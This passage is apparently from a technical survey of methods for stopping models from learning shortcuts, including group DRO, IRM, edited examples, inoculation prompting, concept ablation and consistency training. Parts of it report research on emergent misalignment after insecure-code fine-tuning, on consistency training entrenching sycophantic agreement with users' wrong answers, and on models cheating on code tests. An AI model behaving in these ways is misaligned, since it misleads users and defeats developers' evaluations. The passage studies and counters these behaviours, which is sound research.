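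Group DRO can fail if a large network memorises the 50 exceptions. Training error is then zero in every group, so there is no worst-group error left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping, both of which limit memorisation.

Group DRO also can't help when the groups that would separate the cues are empty, because an empty group has no error to minimise. Of the two groups that remain, one contains all the cows and the other all the camels, so the group labels only repeat the class labels, and the background classifier is perfect in both groups. Lee and colleagues tested this on datasets with every exception removed. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

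| Dataset without exceptions | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| CelebA (open mouth, tied to lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| MultiNLI | 22.8% | 39.8% | 33.3% |

Group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 55.6%, so it had not learned to recognise the birds reliably, even though the improvement looks large. It may have done better than ordinary training because it gives both classes equal weight.

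An environment label records where or when an example was collected, which doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, splits a model into a part Φ that extracts cues from the input and a classifier w that turns the cues into an answer. It solves

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w, Φ),

on the condition that, given Φ, the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment e. Here R_e is the average error in that environment.

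The condition rules out cues whose relationship to the label changes between environments. In the first causal story, X2 matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single level of confidence in it is best for both. X1 meets the condition because its match rate is the same in both. The roles are reversed in the second story, which is how IRM could choose the right cue on both of the paired digit datasets.

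The condition is hard to impose exactly, so researchers replace it with a penalty. Lin and colleagues use

R(w, Φ) + λ · Σ_k [ R_k(w, Φ) − R_k(w_k, Φ) ],

where R is the error on all the data, R_k is environment k's contribution to it, and w_k is a classifier trained for that environment alone. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier would help, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

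In the first story, a model that uses X1 has a logistic loss of 0.562 and no penalty. A model that uses X2 has a lower loss, 0.423, and its penalty is only about 0.010 because the difference between 80% and 90% is small. So λ has to exceed about 14 before the model that uses X1, the stable cue, has a lower penalized loss than the model that uses X2, and about 24 before it has a lower penalized loss than a model that combines both cues. Ruling out a shortcut that varies less between environments takes an even larger λ, and the penalty can't rule out one that doesn't vary at all.

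Lin and colleagues mention reports that IRM works less well in large networks, mainly because of overfitting. The problem resembles the one with group DRO. A network that memorises its training data has almost no error in any environment, which leaves little difference between environments for the penalty to act on.

Information about environments often comes with the data, such as the date of a measurement or the latitude and longitude of a satellite picture. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses such records when nobody has divided the data into environments. It searches for the division by date or place that makes the penalty largest, and trains the model to keep the penalty small under that division. In their experiments, ZIN did about as well as IRM given the true environments.

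### Edited examples and labellers' reasons

Editing photographs can create the missing combinations. If an editor replaces a cow with a camel, keeps the grass and changes the label to "camel", a rule based on the background must get either the original or the edited picture wrong. In the earlier linear model with weights (t, 1 − t, 0) for shape, grass and sand, a picture of grass without a cow is (0, 1, 0). Labeling it 0 means 1 − t = 0, so one edited picture fixes t at 1.

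The editor doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. Replacing only the animal also breaks the link between cows and the fence behind them, even if nobody has noticed the fence. Moving the cow onto sand and keeping the label requires the editor to suspect the background first, and if the fence moves with the cow, that link remains.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

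Each edit takes a person's time, and editing can introduce a new cue. If an editor pastes in all the camels but none of the cows, the cut edges around the animal predict the label. Text has the same problem when workers repeat a habit, such as using "nobody" in many of the false statements they wrote for SNLI. Editors can reduce the risk by editing in both directions, so that pasted cows are as common as pasted camels.

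Labellers can also give their reasons by marking which parts of an input are irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to ordinary training:

λ · Σ ( A · ∂(Σ_k log p_k)/∂x )².

The outer sum runs over all examples and pixels, p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and A is 1 for a pixel a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large when a small change in an irrelevant pixel would change the model's answer.

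In the linear model, the gradient with respect to grass is the weight 1 − t, so marking grass as irrelevant adds a penalty proportional to (1 − t)². This penalty is zero only at t = 1, where the model still fits every label, so the mark selects the solution that uses shape. If the person marks only sand, the choice between shape and grass stays open, because the weight on sand is already zero and the penalty is zero for every t.

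Ross and colleagues trained networks on tiny coloured images whose labels fit two rules. One rule was that all four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Every image satisfied both rules or neither. An ordinary network relied on the corners. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead, without needing any image in which the rules disagreed.

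Labellers' reasons are useful even when two features are completely correlated in the training data, where group DRO has no examples that separate them. But a labeller can only mark a reason that corresponds to a region of the input. Neither a mark nor a heatmap can separate a cow's shape from its colour, because shape and colour occupy the same region.

### Instructions and other statements of intent

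A sentence can show a language model which solution is meant, just as a label on an example where the solutions disagree can. In the two-example prompts described earlier, naming the relevant feature was enough for people and the best models to find the intended solution. An instruction takes almost no effort to write, but it works only on a model that can read and follow it.

Training can improve a model's ability to work out which feature is intended. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary language models on prompts that left the task ambiguous until an instruction or further examples settled it. The models then became much better at this on tasks they had not seen. Fine-tuning on prompts that were unambiguous from the start did not have this effect. The models seem to have needed practice with cases where using the wrong feature led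 to mistakes.

Adding an instruction to the training data can also affect what a model learns from labels that fit two rules. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in two separate 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Both groups requested the *unwanted* behaviour during fine-tuning and dropped the request afterwards. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the researchers removed that sentence.

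The request reduces how much the model has to learn about speaking Spanish. Suppose that without it, the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%. The logarithmic loss is then 4.6, and training reduces it by making the model more likely to speak Spanish in general. If the request already raises the probability to 95%, the loss from the Spanish is only 0.05 and changes the weights little. The request doesn't account for the capitals, so the model still learns those. Betley and colleagues similarly prevented emergent misalignment by saying that the insecure code was for a security class.

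The developer has to know which behaviour is unwanted and be able to describe it. The model must also already respond to a request for that behaviour, since a request that doesn't change its output doesn't change the loss. A model that learns to misbehave when asked may also do so when a user asks.

Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks a concept inside the model instead. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, use interpretability tools to find directions in the model's activations, and a person or another model judges which of them represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove each unwanted direction v, scaled to length 1, from the activation h:

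h′ = h − (h · v)·v.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Training can then reduce the error only by using something other than the first number. The researchers stop removing the direction after fine-tuning.

On models fine-tuned to write insecure code, concept ablation cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the training task, and it needed no new examples. It tries to stop a model from learning a shortcut, whereas SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned one. Both methods depend on someone recognising the unwanted concept. If the wanted and unwanted concepts share a direction, removing that direction blocks both.

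### Can a model's agreement with itself replace outside information?

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts, and it needs few or no human labels. Consistency alone doesn't rule out an unintended solution, because a background classifier that calls every cow on sand a camel is also consistent.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on open language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. One of their tasks was to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews. They kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that didn't, so the labels fit both "is the review positive?" and "does it mention ambiance?". The experiment had three steps:

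1. Fine-tune a model on 2,019 of these reviews.
2. Have the model label further reviews, using a consistency method to choose or revise its answers. One method, for example, generates three answers and keeps the one that the model finds most probable.
3. Fine-tune the model on the answers from the second step.

The model was then tested on 4,279 reviews in which the two cues disagreed, to see how often it followed the mention of ambiance. Across 173 runs with five methods of this kind, reliance on this shortcut fell in about half the runs and rose in the rest. No method changed it by as much as 4 percentage points on average.

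Two further methods skip the second step and train the model to respond to a prompt containing a biasing cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. The one that compares the model's answers reduced reliance on ambiance in 14 of 20 runs, by 13.2 points on average. The one that compares activations reduced it in 6 of 20 runs and increased it by 9.5 points on average. Neither count differs reliably from what chance would produce (p = 0.12 for each). Both methods also need some outside information, because someone has to decide which part of the prompt shouldn't matter.

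Consistency training can even strengthen a shortcut. In another task, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and was always right. The examples fit both "check the arithmetic" and "agree with the user". Consistency training reduced agreement with wrong answers in only 25% of 174 runs. The effect was strong in base Llama models but close to zero in versions already trained on human feedback, which is a form of outside information.

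The same methods often reduced other faults, such as cheating on code tests, in runs where those faults were less stable. How consistency training changes a model therefore depends on which behaviour is already dominant, which may not be the intended one.

### Declining disputed inputs

If none of this information is available in time, a system can answer just the inputs on which all the candidate solutions agree and refer the rest to a person. If two solutions disagree on a share p of the inputs, the system's coverage, meaning the share it answers, is 1 − p. In the earlier example of 1,000 target photographs with 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, coverage would be 90%. On the Waterbirds test data, where half the birds appear on the wrong background, it would be 50%.

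Declining to answer when the solutions disagree protects against choosing the wrong one, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. Suppose a bird classifier and a background classifier each identify their own cue correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On the Waterbirds test data, the answers they agree on are 95% accurate, whether the developer wanted to classify the bird or the background. A developer who picked one classifier without knowing which was right could get only 50% accuracy.

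Coverage falls quickly as the number of solutions grows. If K yes-or-no cues vary independently and each gives the right answer on half of the inputs, all K agree on a fraction 2^(1−K) of them. With the four cues in the collages of Teney and colleagues, that is one input in eight. Adding irrelevant solutions, such as ones that react to camera noise, lowers coverage without making the answers safer.

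The method also needs candidates that differ. If they all rely on the same shortcut, as retrained networks often do, the system will give wrong answers instead of referring those cases. A rule that declines to answer only when a single model is unsure has the same weakness.

Most of the referrals may come from one group. If one solution detects collapsed lungs and the other detects chest drains, they disagree about untreated patients with a collapsed lung. A hospital would therefore have to make sure that a radiologist saw the referred X-rays promptly.

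Each referral also produces a label on a disputed input, so the first few labels can settle which solution is intended. The system can then answer similar inputs itself. This doesn't work if the right answer depends on who is asking, as with the plastic cow outside the restaurant. In that case, the developer needs a separate classifier for each use or has to tell the system which use each request is for.
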